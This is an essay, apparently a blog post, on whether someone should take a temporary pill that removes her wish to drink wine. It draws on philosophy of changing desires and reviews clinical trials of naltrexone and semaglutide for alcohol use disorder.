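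The same reader pointed out that an allergy drug doesn't change what anyone wants. Before taking it, the sufferer wants to stop sneezing, and afterwards he is glad he has. The drug changes his body's reaction to pollen, while Gandhi's pill would change Gandhi's aims. The drinking pill is like Gandhi's because the drinker wants wine for its own sake, and the pill would remove that desire. So she can't dismiss her wish for wine just by comparing it to an allergy.

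Another reader applied the question to eating meat. Someone who decides that eating meat is wrong may want to lose the appetite for it, and someone who decides that it is fine may want to lose the revulsion at slaughter. But removing every feeling that conflicts with the decision makes it harder to notice later if the decision was wrong. This is more worrying for moral convictions than for drinking, because the drinker wants to quit for the sake of her sleep and her marriage, and she can still check on both after taking the pill.

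A third reader thought the test was useful as long as nobody treated it as a definition, which seems about right. If the drinker would give up her desire for wine but not her concern for her daughter, she has learned something about her priorities, but not that wine is worthless, because people also willingly give up good things for better ones.

### If the happier life always wins

Charlie's case seems to support choosing whatever would make a person's life go best, regardless of their present aims. On this view, Charlie should take the cure because he would be much happier, whatever he thinks of it beforehand.

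The philosopher Richard Arneson described a pill that makes this view hard to accept. He imagines that he is married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these attachments with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easy to satisfy, so over his lifetime he would get more of what he wanted. If a good life is one in which a person's desires are satisfied, he should take the pill and leave Sam.

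John Rawls complained that such views treat us as "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment for a life with more satisfaction overall. Someone could accept that description of himself, but he probably would not love Sam very much.

A more precise reply is that the new desires exist only if Arneson takes the pill, so he isn't neglecting anyone's desire for sermons if he refuses. By contrast, a man of thirty who won't save for his old age because he doesn't care about it now is neglecting a desire he will have, since he will want money at seventy whether he saves or not. Some philosophers think that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. We can similarly say that we have reason to satisfy desires but no reason to create new desires and satisfy them.

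Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug supports this. Somebody injects you with it, and from then on you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose. You always have enough of the drug, and neither the injections nor the desire is pleasant or painful in itself. You now satisfy an extra desire every day, but it would be odd to say that the person who first injected you had done you a favour.

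The reply also works better for Charlie's case than the present-aims standard does. If he refuses the cure, he will be miserable next year and the year after. The pill doesn't create that suffering, so we can count it even though he doesn't care about it today. Similarly, the drinker will have tired mornings if she doesn't take her pill.

The reply is hard to state as a general rule, though. Suppose a man is about to swallow Arneson's pill because he thinks it is a mint. If we count the desires he would have if nobody interfered, we have to count the ones he would get from the pill, and there seems to be no reason to warn him. If we count only the desires he has now, we can warn him, but we must ignore desires he will acquire naturally over the next few years. Defenders of the reply need to count the natural desires and exclude those from the pill, which is hard to do without first deciding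 which changes of desire are legitimate.

### Sharon and Chloe

Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, sets morality aside and asks when a big change of this kind is good for the person who undergoes it. She argues that the best choice for a person is the one that leads to the future with the most good in it for them, and that neither their present nor their past desires determine what is good for them then. Her view allows for different theories of what makes a life good, including those based on pleasure, friendship or achievement.

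Hawkins supports the view with the case of Sharon, a painter who has suffered from major depression since early adulthood. Sharon can't paint during depressive episodes, and they damage her relationships. But she has come to think of depression as something she must endure to be an artist, and she is even a little proud of it. A drug would end her depression, but it would also change her personality enough that she would stop painting, as she fears. She would then find other work that she liked as much, do better at it, form lasting relationships and consider the drug an excellent choice. Hawkins thinks it would be good for Sharon to take the drug, although she doesn't want to now.

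Sharon is a harder case for the present-aims standard than Charlie, because she isn't wrong about what the drug would do. Hawkins also stipulates that Sharon wouldn't now see the new life as good for her in any way. This counts against the argument that she wants to be free of suffering or to have people close to her, and that these present aims outweigh her attachment to painting.

But future welfare also seems to justify too much. Hawkins imagines a scientist who offers a woman called Chloe "the magnificent alteration", a procedure that would erase all her memories, beliefs and values and give her whatever personality most often makes people happy. Chloe's life is already going fairly well and would go much better afterwards, but she is appalled. Hawkins shares the common intuition that the procedure couldn't be the best thing for her.

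Many people would explain this by saying that the happy woman who wakes up won't be Chloe, but Hawkins doubts it. She borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which your captors are going to wipe your mind, fill it with false memories and then torture you. Most of us would still fear the torture, which suggests that we expect to be there to feel it. If we're right, Chloe would survive the procedure and enjoy her new life.

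Chloe might survive what the scientist does to her but lose her character. Sharon might also count as having a new character, because a few years after taking the drug she would care very little about most of what matters to her now. Hawkins finds that theories of the self don't specify how much a person can change while remaining the same self. If we use these theories to protect Chloe from the scientist, we may also prevent Sharon's cure.

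Her own suggestion is to look at what a person loses by starting again. After a radical change, a person may no longer enjoy her old friends or be good at her old job, and replacing them takes years. Sharon is young and depression is already spoiling much of what she has, so the change is worth it. Chloe has more to lose and would rarely gain enough to make up for it.

These drawbacks explain why such changes are usually a bad idea. They don't quite explain Chloe's horror, because many people would think she should refuse even if her new life were good enough to outweigh them. Hawkins replies that such cases would be very rare, and admits she hasn't entirely solved the problem.

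Arneson's pill would require little effort at the start, since he could begin watching television that evening. Hawkins argues against the theory that pleasure is the only good. If it were true, she says, radical changes would be worthwhile far more often, because people could replace their friends with simpler pleasures. If love and absorbing work are good in themselves, Arneson would give them up and get nothing comparable in return, so even someone who considers only his future has a reason to refuse the pill on his behalf.

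The downsides are small for most drinkers, though not for the wine buyer. Most may have a few awkward evenings until they find something to do instead of drinking.

### Not knowing what the other life is like

Even if future welfare should decide, people may not be able to tell which future is better. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences both teach us something we couldn't learn any other way and change what we care about most. Becoming a parent is her main example. Before having a child, a woman can't imagine what it will be like for her, and she doesn't know what she will want once she has one. So she can't choose by imagining the two lives and picking the one she would prefer. Paul suggests that she ask herself instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

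Critics reply that we can often find out how good an experience is without knowing how it feels, by asking people who have had it. Suppose four in ten parents value having a child at 2 and the other six value it at 4. Someone who resembles them can expect a value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, and can compare that with the value of staying childless. This works only if one person's 4 means the same as another's. It also relies on parents' testimony, and having children may have changed what they value.

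Taking the drinking pill is very different from becoming a parent, because the drinker already knows what it is like not to want wine. She doesn't want it at breakfast. She may not know what it is like to sit through a wedding without wanting any, and in that case Paul's suggestion seems sensible. If she is curious, she has a reason to take one dose, even if she can't predict how much she will enjoy the wedding.

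### Giving both selves a say

Pettigrew thinks neither the earlier self nor the later one should decide alone. He came to the problem while considering whether to adopt a child. He preferred his life as it was, but expected to prefer being a parent if he became one. On Cardiff University's blog, he says in such cases he should treat himself as a "corporate entity", a group of selves with different values who together make up one person.

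Pettigrew also considers appealing to second-order desires. Someone unsure about adopting a child could ask whether they would rather be the sort of person who puts friends first or the sort who puts a child first. But Pettigrew points out that this second-order desire is likely to change along with the first-order one. Before adopting, the person would rather keep their present values, and afterwards they would rather have a parent's.

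His own proposal is a weighted average. Each self rates the outcomes, and the person choosing multiplies each self's ratings by how much that self should count and adds up the results. The future selves who count are those who would exist if the person made the choice.

In an invented example, a wine lover with no wish to quit rates a life with wine at 8 and a sober life at 5. If she took a permanent version of the pill, she would rate the sober life at 9. By the present-aims standard, she should refuse the pill, because 5 is less than 8. If only her later satisfaction counts, she should take it, because 9 is more than 8.

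Now give her present self a weight of w and her later self the rest, 1 − w. The sober life gets

5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w.

If she refuses the pill, her later self will also rate a life with wine at 8, so that life scores 8 whatever the weights are. The sober life scores 9 − 4w, which equals 8 when w = 1/4. She should therefore take the pill if her present self gets less than a quarter of the weight, and refuse it if her present self gets more. With equal weights, for example, the sober life scores only 7.

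The answer therefore depends on how much weight each self gets, and Pettigrew acknowledges that his approach raises the question of how to choose the weights. We might weight the wine lover's selves by how long they last, in which case forty years of sobriety would easily outweigh one afternoon of deciding. Or we might give more weight to selves who are closely connected to the one who is choosing, as Pettigrew does in his book. This would help with Chloe, who has hardly anything in common with the woman she would become. But someone who loses only her desire for wine remains closely connected to her earlier self, so her later self should count for quite a lot. The fact that the pill changes so little would then count in favour of taking it, even though the wine lover doesn't want to.

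The result also depends on how much the later self enjoys things. If a stronger pill made her so enthusiastic about sobriety that she rated it at 100, she should take it unless her present self had more than about 97 per cent of the weight. Capping the ratings at 10 would reduce this effect, since she should then refuse any pill if her present self had more than 40 per cent. The ratings also have to use the same scale. If her 9 after the pill expresses only as much satisfaction as a 7 did before it, the sober life gets 7 − 2w, and she should refuse the pill whatever the weights.

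The woman who already wants to quit doesn't have to decide which self to trust, as Sharon and the wine lover do, because both of her selves prefer the sober life. Suppose she rates a life with wine at 5 and a sober life at 8, and would rate the sober life at 9 after taking the pill. If her present rating has weight w, the average for the sober life is 9 − w, which is never less than 8, while life with wine stays at 5. The pill is therefore the better choice by her present aims, her later satisfaction and every average of the two.

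Agreement of this kind could serve as a rule. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways for AI systems that can change what their users want to decide which of a user's preferences to satisfy, and found problems with all eight. One of their own proposals is that a system should act only if every self the user might become would think the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This rule would allow the drinker's pill but not the wine lover's. But it is extremely cautious, and may allow nothing at all when a person's possible selves disagree, as in the case of Sharon, who would have to stay depressed.

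### When a pill produces its own approval

If the wine lover took the pill, she would probably say afterwards that she was glad. We naturally treat this as evidence that she chose well. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for governments that "nudge" people, for example by putting an option at the top of a list. By their test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it influences are happy with both the influence and their decision once they know all about the nudge.

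Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives an example in which this test goes badly wrong. He imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child, but his government wants him to adopt and uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to persuade him. He eventually gives in, and comes to love the child so much that when the government reveals its methods, he says he is happy that it used them. The nudge passes the test, but only because it led him to change his values, and it hardly respected his right to run his own life. Pettigrew explains that Paul and Sunstein had raised this worry themselves.

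His approval still has some value. He loves a real child, and if the child is flourishing, he may be right that the adoption was good. But he can't use that love to show that the blackmail was legitimate.

Pettigrew notes that requiring approval at some other time doesn't help. Requiring it while a person has the desire would vindicate the contented alcoholic, and requiring it beforehand would count against the reluctant father.

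In Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic", which came up in the replies to the Gandhi post, a pacifist wants to kill the robber who shot his girlfriend but can't bring himself to do it. He buys a drug that convinces him that people are just meat and don't matter, then shoots the robber and feels no remorse. The drug is temporary, but by the end of the story he is planning to get a permanent version. If he told us he was satisfied with it, we wouldn't conclude that it had been a good purchase.

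We learn less from someone's approval of a change the more likely she would have been to approve of a bad one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pill is as likely to be bad for a woman as good for her. If it is good for her, she has a 95 per cent chance of approving of it afterwards. If it is bad for her, the chance is still 80 per cent, because the pill also makes people like it. When she says that she approves, the chance that it was good for her rises only from 50 per cent to about 54. If she says that she regrets it, the chance falls to 20 per cent. We learn much more from her regret because she feels it despite the pill's effect on her attitude.

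The drinking pill shouldn't be as bad as this, because it doesn't change her opinion of pills or her wish for clear mornings. If only 40 per cent of the women it harmed approved of it, her approval would raise the chance that it had been good for her from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

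## What existing drugs do to the wish to drink

The imaginary pill removes the drinker's wish for wine, leaves her other desires alone, and wears off after a month. Real drugs might do none of this. Researchers have tested several drugs on people who drink too much, and the results show which parts of the thought experiment are realistic.

Most of these people have alcohol use disorder, meaning they have trouble controlling their drinking even though it is harming them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved three drugs for it: disulfiram, naltrexone and acamprosate. Some doctors also prescribe semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, which the FDA has approved for diabetes and obesity but not for alcohol use disorder. A doctor choosing among these drugs would have to consider a patient's liver and other medicines, but the drinker's question is about how each drug changes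 her motives.

### Which pill each drug resembles

Disulfiram stops the body from fully breaking down alcohol. A toxic by-product builds up, and anyone who drinks while taking the drug soon feels flushed and sick. Unlike the aversion pill, disulfiram would leave the champagne at the wedding smelling as good to her as ever. She would turn it down because she knew what would happen if she drank it. The drug works much like the gun in Caplan's test, giving her a strong new reason not to drink and leaving her desire as it was. If her husband secretly swapped the tablets for sugar pills, she would be just as afraid to drink until she found out. A trial that compares disulfiram with a placebo can therefore make the drug look useless, since both groups are afraid to drink.

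Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, which produce some of the pleasure of drinking. Nalmefene, which some European doctors prescribe, acts on the same receptors. A woman on either drug may still want the champagne, but she enjoys it less. Both drugs resemble the pill in the first section that only stopped alcohol from giving pleasure.

Doctors prescribe acamprosate mainly to people who have already stopped drinking, to help them stay sober. Nobody is sure how it works, but the usual explanation is that it calms brain activity that heavy drinking has disturbed. If that is right, acamprosate eases a discomfort that people drink to relieve. None of the four pills does this. Acamprosate might suit someone who wants wine only to feel better, a desire the standard pill would leave in place.

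Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and it seems closest to the standard pill. Öz (2026), in *Ozempic-Like Drugs Could Have a Surprising Effect on Alcohol Cravings*, describes people who order a drink they would normally enjoy and then barely want to touch it. But people who take the drug and still enjoy drinking have no change to report, so we need trials to find out how common this loss of interest is.

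### Drinking in order to stop wanting to drink

The psychologist John David Sinclair thought that naltrexone could eventually remove the desire for alcohol if people drank while taking it. On his account, heavy drinkers have learned to want alcohol because it has repeatedly rewarded them. In the Sinclair method, they take naltrexone about an hour before drinking, and only on days when they drink. Alcohol then stops rewarding them, and the learned desire should fade. Psychologists call this extinction, and it is also why a dog that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opener will eventually stop if no food ever follows.

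A simple equation from learning theory shows how this might work:

new V = V + a(R − V)

V is the strength of her desire before an evening's drinking, R is the reward she gets from it, and a is how fast she learns. Suppose that V starts at 100, a is 0.05, and naltrexone reduces R to 0. Her desire falls to 95 after one evening of drinking on naltrexone, and to about 21 after thirty. If she takes the tablet but doesn't drink, she learns nothing about alcohol and her desire stays at 100. If she reaches 21 and then drinks once without naltrexone, for a reward of 100, her desire climbs back to about 25. If naltrexone blocks only half the reward, her desire is about 61 after thirty evenings and never falls below 50.

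A woman who wants to quit would therefore have to keep drinking for months. She would also have to decide every evening whether to take the tablet, since she could have the old pleasure back by skipping it.

If Sinclair is right, naltrexone should do little for people who don't drink while taking it, and its benefits should outlast the treatment. The evidence on the first point is mixed. *Effectiveness of Alcohol Use Disorder Pharmacotherapies by Sex* describes a pooled analysis of two trials in which 211 people, all abstinent at the start, took 50 mg of naltrexone or a placebo every day for 12 weeks alongside therapy. Men on naltrexone had more abstinent days and fewer heavy drinking days than men on the placebo, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations on each measure. But some of them drank during the trial, so extinction could have played a part. In another trial, 307 abstinent people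 took 100 mg of naltrexone or a placebo every day for 16 weeks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in abstinent days. Sinclair's account would explain this result, but so would naltrexone having only a small effect in general.

Glenn-Milo Santos and colleagues tested something closer to the Sinclair method in *Targeted Oral Naltrexone for Mild to Moderate Alcohol Use Disorder Among Sexual and Gender Minority Men* (2022). For 12 weeks, 120 men had weekly counselling and took 50 mg of naltrexone or a placebo when they craved alcohol or expected to drink heavily. The naltrexone group had about a quarter fewer binge-drinking days and reported less craving. Six months after the treatment ended, they were still binge drinking less than the placebo group.

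Extinction predicts a benefit that lasts six months. But twelve easier weeks might also have let the men find other things to do on a Friday night, and those habits could have lasted without any change in what they had learned about alcohol. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could give everyone naltrexone, ask half of them to drink on it and half to abstain, and measure their craving after the tablets stopped. The trials described so far didn't do this. They support the claim that naltrexone helps some people drink less, but they don't show whether Sinclair's explanation is correct.

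The results are also less encouraging for women. In the pooled analysis, naltrexone made no significant difference for women, but there were fewer than sixty of them, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect. *Sex and Gender Effects in Recovery From Alcohol Use Disorder* reports a trial in which injected naltrexone reduced heavy drinking in men but not in women, and notes that women tend to have more side effects.

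### The semaglutide trials

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, studied 48 people, 34 of them women, who averaged around three drinks a day, about as much as the drinker does. Unlike her, they weren't trying to cut down, and the researchers excluded anyone who was. Half received weekly semaglutide injections for nine weeks, at 0.25 mg for four weeks and then 0.5 mg, with an optional increase to 1 mg at the end. The other half received a placebo.

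Before treatment and again near its end, the researchers offered each participant their favourite drink in a laboratory. They paid people to hold off for up to 50 minutes, then let them drink as they pleased for two hours. Semaglutide didn't affect whether people drank or how long they waited. But among the 25 people with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less once they started, a medium to large effect. At home they craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, though they drank on as many days as before.

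Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado tested semaglutide tablets instead of injections. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that they gave 50 people who wanted help with their drinking either a placebo or semaglutide, at 3 mg a day for four weeks and 7 mg a day for another four. Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) describes the main test, in which participants who had been treated for six weeks held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes, then rated how much they wanted it. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. In daily life, however, the semaglutide group had fewer heavy drinking days, drank less when they drank and reported less craving.

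A larger trial used a higher dose for longer. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, recruited 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted treatment. The participants drank about a bottle of wine's worth of alcohol a day, far more than the drinker. Everyone could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Half also had weekly semaglutide injections for 26 weeks, with the dose rising to 2.4 mg if they could tolerate it.

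At the start, both groups had about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. By the end, the semaglutide group had about 5 and the placebo group about 9. After adjusting for small differences at the start, Klausen and colleagues estimated that semaglutide reduced heavy drinking days by 13.7 percentage points more than placebo, or about four days in 30. The effect size was 0.57 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium. Some participants hardly responded, even at the highest dose.

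Klausen and colleagues cite analyses in which injected naltrexone prevented about 1.2 heavy drinking days a month and acamprosate did not significantly change the number. Semaglutide looks better, but the people in its trial began with 17 heavy days and so had more room to improve. Schacht's team think researchers still need to compare the drugs directly.

Other drugs in the same family have had both worse and better results. Exenatide, an older one, didn't reduce heavy drinking overall in a 26-week trial, although it did in people with obesity. *GLP-1 Analogues in the Neurobiology of Addiction* reports that brain scans of people on exenatide showed a weaker response to pictures and other reminders of alcohol in areas involved in reward. So a drug can weaken the brain's response to reminders of alcohol without making the average patient drink much less. The drug company Altimmune (2026) announced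 that its drug pemvidutide had worked well in a trial of 100 people with moderate to severe alcohol use disorder. In the last four weeks, 42 per cent of those on the drug had no heavy drinking days, compared with 17 per cent of those on the placebo.

| Drug | People | Weeks | Finished | Heavy drinking days compared with placebo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide, injected | 127 | 26 | 58 | No significant difference overall | *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*; *GLP-1 Analogues in the Neurobiology of Addiction* |
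| Semaglutide, injected, low dose | 48 | 9 | 42 | Greater fall over time | Hendershot and colleagues |
| Semaglutide, tablets | 50 | 8 | 47 | Significantly fewer | AJMC |
| Semaglutide, injected, up to 2.4 mg | 108 | 26 | 88 | About 4 fewer in 30 days | Klausen and colleagues |
| Pemvidutide, injected | 100 | 24 | 79 | About 6 fewer in 30 days | Altimmune |

### Can we believe what people say they drank?

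Most of these results depend on people counting their own drinks. In the Copenhagen trial, the placebo group reported drinking nearly half as much as before, but their average level of PEth, a substance that forms in the blood when someone drinks, didn't change. Altimmune's placebo group reported 2.75 fewer heavy drinking days a week while their PEth rose slightly.

Participants may have described their drinking too favorably, to the researchers or to themselves. The Copenhagen result also has a more innocent possible explanation. Klausen and colleagues knew from experience that people often cut down after the first telephone interview, so some participants may already have been drinking less when they gave their first blood sample. Either way, the drinker shouldn't rely entirely on her memory to judge a month on the pill, and could count the empty bottles as a check.

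PEth fell in the semaglutide group, so these people really did drink less. But we can't tell from this why they did, and many of them could probably guess what they were taking. The Copenhagen nurses gave the injections to people wearing blindfolds and listening to music through headphones, so that nobody would hear the click of the semaglutide pen. However, 57 per cent of the semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7 per cent of the placebo group. In Schacht's trial, people on the placebo were more likely to guess their group correctly. These guesses matter because people may try harder to drink less if they think they are on a famous new drug, and may give up if they think they are on the placebo.

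Another doubt is whether people drank less because semaglutide made them feel sick, which would make it a version of the aversion pill. Klausen and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the nausea mostly passed while the effect on drinking continued. They couldn't rule out that people were avoiding the calories in alcohol, and those who lost more weight on semaglutide also tended to cut down more on heavy drinking. But in Schacht's trial, people drank less even though the two groups didn't differ significantly in weight change, so weight loss can't be the whole explanation.

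### The third glass, not the first

Semaglutide seems to have less effect than the standard pill on the wish to start drinking. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) reports the most consistent improvements in heavy drinking and in the number of drinks people have on a drinking day. Results are less consistent for how often people drink and for craving in the laboratory.

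The closest test in these trials to the waiter offering champagne was Schacht's laboratory session, in which participants spent three minutes with a favourite drink. Someone on the standard pill would have been indifferent, but the people on semaglutide wanted the drink about as much as those on the placebo. However, a single rating from 50 people could easily miss a modest effect, and the same participants reported less craving at home. Hendershot and colleagues suggest that semaglutide might make people feel they have had enough sooner. If so, the woman offered champagne would still accept and enjoy it, but would leave half the glass.

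That wouldn't suit a woman who wants to stop completely. It might be ideal for the woman in the previous section who plans on one glass but then wants three, because low-dose semaglutide seems to act mainly on the wish for more. Schacht says in UCHealth's *GLP-1 weight-loss drugs may cut drinking and alcohol cravings, new study finds* (2026) that most people with alcohol use disorder want to control their drinking rather than abstain.

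Higher doses may also affect whether people drink at all on a given day. In Copenhagen, the semaglutide group gained about three more alcohol-free days in 30 than the placebo group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of days without alcohol rose by 38.9 percentage points on pemvidutide and 20.5 on the placebo, a statistically significant difference.

None of the trials shows that semaglutide strengthens anyone's resolve. Participants in Hendershot and colleagues' trial could earn money by waiting to drink, and semaglutide didn't help them wait. They also drank less without having set out to, so semaglutide, unlike the resolve pill, doesn't need an existing resolution to work.

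### Do other pleasures fade too?

Besides its effect on drinking, semaglutide reduces appetite, which is why most people take it. In the Copenhagen trial, 35 per cent of the semaglutide group reported a loss of appetite, compared with 15 per cent of the placebo group, and 24 per cent developed an aversion to food, compared with 2 per cent. The semaglutide group lost 11 kg on average. A drinker who wanted to lose weight might be delighted, but one who loved cooking for her friends might enjoy it less.

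The trials included too few people who used drugs other than alcohol to show whether semaglutide weakens the desire for rewards in general. Hendershot and colleagues found that people on semaglutide cut down more on cigarettes, but only 13 of their participants smoked. Klausen and colleagues found no effect among 31 smokers. Cannabis use fell in Schacht's trial, but only 11 participants used it, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

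A drug that dulled every pleasure would probably make people miserable, and there is little sign of that. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on symptoms of depression. In Copenhagen, people on semaglutide rated their psychological health slightly higher than those on the placebo did. The questionnaire included questions about how much they enjoyed life and whether they could accept their appearance, so some of the improvement might have come from losing weight. Ratings of overall quality of life didn't differ. Schacht says that the FDA removed a warning about suicidal thoughts from semaglutide early in 2026, after analysing data on many thousands of patients and finding no increase in risk.

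But a particular loss may not show up in an average. A woman could be in good spirits and still have stopped looking forward to concerts. Neither Hendershot's team nor Klausen's measured whether people kept their interest in music, sex or company, so their trials can't show that the change was as narrow as the thought experiment requires. The same question applies to naltrexone, because the opioid receptors it blocks are also involved in other pleasures. The naltrexone trials described above measured drinking and craving, and those measures can't answer the question.

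Most people on semaglutide take it to lose weight or control their diabetes, and some find that, as a side effect, they no longer want alcohol. Hendershot and colleagues write that far more people with alcohol use disorder already take drugs of this family than take the drugs approved to treat the disorder. Many of them may never have considered whether they wanted to change their wish to drink.

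### What happens when the drug stops

We don't know whether people go back to their old drinking after they stop taking semaglutide. Klausen and colleagues telephoned participants five weeks after the trial to check that they were safe, but collected no data on drinking after week 26. Schacht told UCHealth that no trial had followed patients after they stopped, and he thought it very possible the benefit wouldn't last. He doesn't see this as a fault, since people also take blood-pressure tablets for years.

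Lähteenvuo, Tiihonen and colleagues (2024), in *Repurposing Semaglutide and Liraglutide for Alcohol Use Disorder*, followed people with alcohol use disorder for a median of more than eight years. They compared times when each person was using a GLP-1 drug with times when the same person wasn't. The risk of alcohol-related hospitalization was markedly lower while people were using the drugs, especially semaglutide.

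Comparing people with themselves rules out the explanation that those who take semaglutide are simply more careful, but it doesn't show that the protection ends when the drug does. A man who starts drinking heavily again may stop collecting his prescriptions, in which case the drinking caused the gap in treatment. People may also start the drug during a good period, when they feel able to look after themselves.

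The thought experiment assumes that the old desire returns in full on the thirty-first day. With semaglutide, it would return more gradually, because the body takes about a week to clear half of a dose. Santos's trial suggests that some benefits of naltrexone can last for months. If a drug works partly by letting people learn new habits, the woman deciding whether to renew will have changed somewhat since her first dose, even with none of the drug left in her body.

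### Do people keep taking it?

In the Copenhagen trial, 6 of the 54 people on semaglutide dropped out, compared with 14 of the 54 on placebo, but the difference in dropout over time could have been due to chance. Four of the six left because of side effects, one because the drug wasn't working, and one lost contact with the researchers. None of the six said they left because they missed alcohol, although one might expect people to give up a drug that takes away something they enjoy. Five people in the placebo group left because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere.

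This is weak evidence that people were glad to lose the wish to drink, because semaglutide also made them lose weight. The five who sought out the drug may have wanted that as much as sobriety. All the participants had also asked for help with their drinking, and they saw a nurse every week. Fewer than half of the people in the exenatide trial finished it. Of the 50 people on pemvidutide, 10 stopped treatment, five of them because of side effects that the researchers attributed to the drug. About as many people, 11, stopped treatment on the placebo.

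Hendershot and colleagues report that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans with alcohol use disorder receive medication for it. They blame the small choice of drugs, stigma, and that many people haven't heard of the drugs. Some people may also refuse medication because they like drinking, but we can't tell from this figure how many.

We should know more in 2028. BioSpace's *Altimmune gears up for FDA meeting on pivotal Phase 3 trial* reports that Eli Lilly is running two trials of a related drug, brenipatide, each designed to treat 1,100 people for 56 weeks. A year is long enough for the novelty to wear off and for people to spend Christmas and a summer holiday with little interest in wine.

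### More in control, or less themselves?

Several trials used a craving questionnaire that comes close to asking about control. It asks how often and how strongly people have thought about drinking, and how hard it would have been to resist a drink if they had known there was a bottle in the house. In the Copenhagen trial, scores on its 30-point scale fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo. But the score combines all the answers, so a woman who no longer wants to drink could get the same score as one who badly wants to but finds it easier to resist, though the first has had the standard pill's effect and the second the resolve pill's.

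Neither Hendershot's team nor Klausen's measured whether people felt less like themselves. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* counts social media posts among the basic sources of information on how these drugs affect drinking, but the people who post are probably those with something striking to report, so their stories can't replace that measurement. Interviews would be more useful. Kennett and colleagues, for example, found in interviews that addicted people spoke openly about enjoying drugs. In the last week of a trial, researchers could ask participants whether they missed wanting a drink, and whether they would keep taking the drug if it did nothing for their weight. They could repeat the questions two months after the last injection.

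## How far a time limit, a narrow scope and low stakes make the pill safe to trust

Real drugs wear off gradually and may dull other appetites, but the imaginary pill has firm limits on how long it lasts, what it affects and, for most drinkers, how much harm a mistake would do. These limits make the pill safer for a woman to try even if she isn't sure it's a good idea, but each limit can fail, and she may not be able to tell when it has.

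### Fifteen minutes of madness

A time limit works perfectly in "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a story in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man breaks into Parfit's house and hears him calling the police, who can't get there for fifteen minutes. The man orders Parfit to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting Parfit's children in five minutes if he doesn't. Parfit sees no good answer. If he hands over the gold, the man may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If he refuses, the man may kill one child to show that he is serious.

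Parfit imagines having a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tries torture, Parfit begs him to go on. Threats no longer work on Parfit, and he would be a poor witness in that state, so the robber may as well run away.

Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. He admits that he might hurt his children before the police arrive, but he has no gun, so the drug is less dangerous than the robber.

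The drug's short duration is not the only reason it is safe. The emergency will soon be over, so Parfit won't need a second dose. The drug also wears off whether or not the drugged Parfit wants it to. If he had a loaded gun in his desk, fifteen minutes would be long enough for him to kill everyone, and the drug would wear off too late to do more than let him understand what he had done.

The drinker's problem will still be there next month, so she will have to decide whether to take another dose. Her good reasons for taking the first one don't guarantee that she will decide well. Parfit (2001) argued that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. In his example, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is sensible, but it is still irrational for him to ask the robber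 to shoot his children.

### Who decides on the thirty-first day

A pill that wears off after a month is supposed to let the woman decide again with the motives she had before she first took it, but whether it does depends on when she decides. Suppose her doctor likes patients to take the next dose in the fourth week, so that there is no gap. Then she will make each later decision while she has no wish for wine, and the time limit will make no practical difference.

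In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a similar problem from his childhood. After seeing a film about an Antarctic expedition, he decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. The decision was easy at bedtime, when he was warm. In the night he woke too cold to fetch the blanket and resolved to put it back the next day. But at the next bedtime he was warm again and left it off.

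The boy was sane and undrugged, but he never made the decision while he was cold. Likewise, if the drinker notices what her evenings lack only when she is off the pill, but always renews it while she is on it, what she noticed may never affect her decision.

Waiting for the pill to wear off has the opposite problem. She took it because she didn't trust her decisions at seven in the evening. At that hour on the thirty-first day, she wants a glass of wine, and the easiest way to get one is not to renew the pill.

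Schelling mentions a company dining room that takes lunch orders by telephone at 9:30, when food tempts people least, and serves only what they ordered. The drinker could make her decision at breakfast on the thirty-second day, when she is off the pill but not yet thirsty. But she may then resemble the warm boy, because at breakfast she can barely recall what she liked about the wine. It might help if she wrote down at seven in the evening what she wants and why, and read it the next morning before deciding.

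### A three-day change that lasts

Even a person who decides after the effect has worn off may not judge as he did before. This happens in Greg Egan's "Axiomatic", the story about the pacifist and the robber. The robber had shot the pacifist's wife, Amy, and the pacifist buys an implant and sets it for three days. Such an implant can work for "anything from an hour to infinity", according to a passage quoted in a Strange Horizons review. Replies to erratio's post mistakenly describe the implant as a drug and Amy as his girlfriend.

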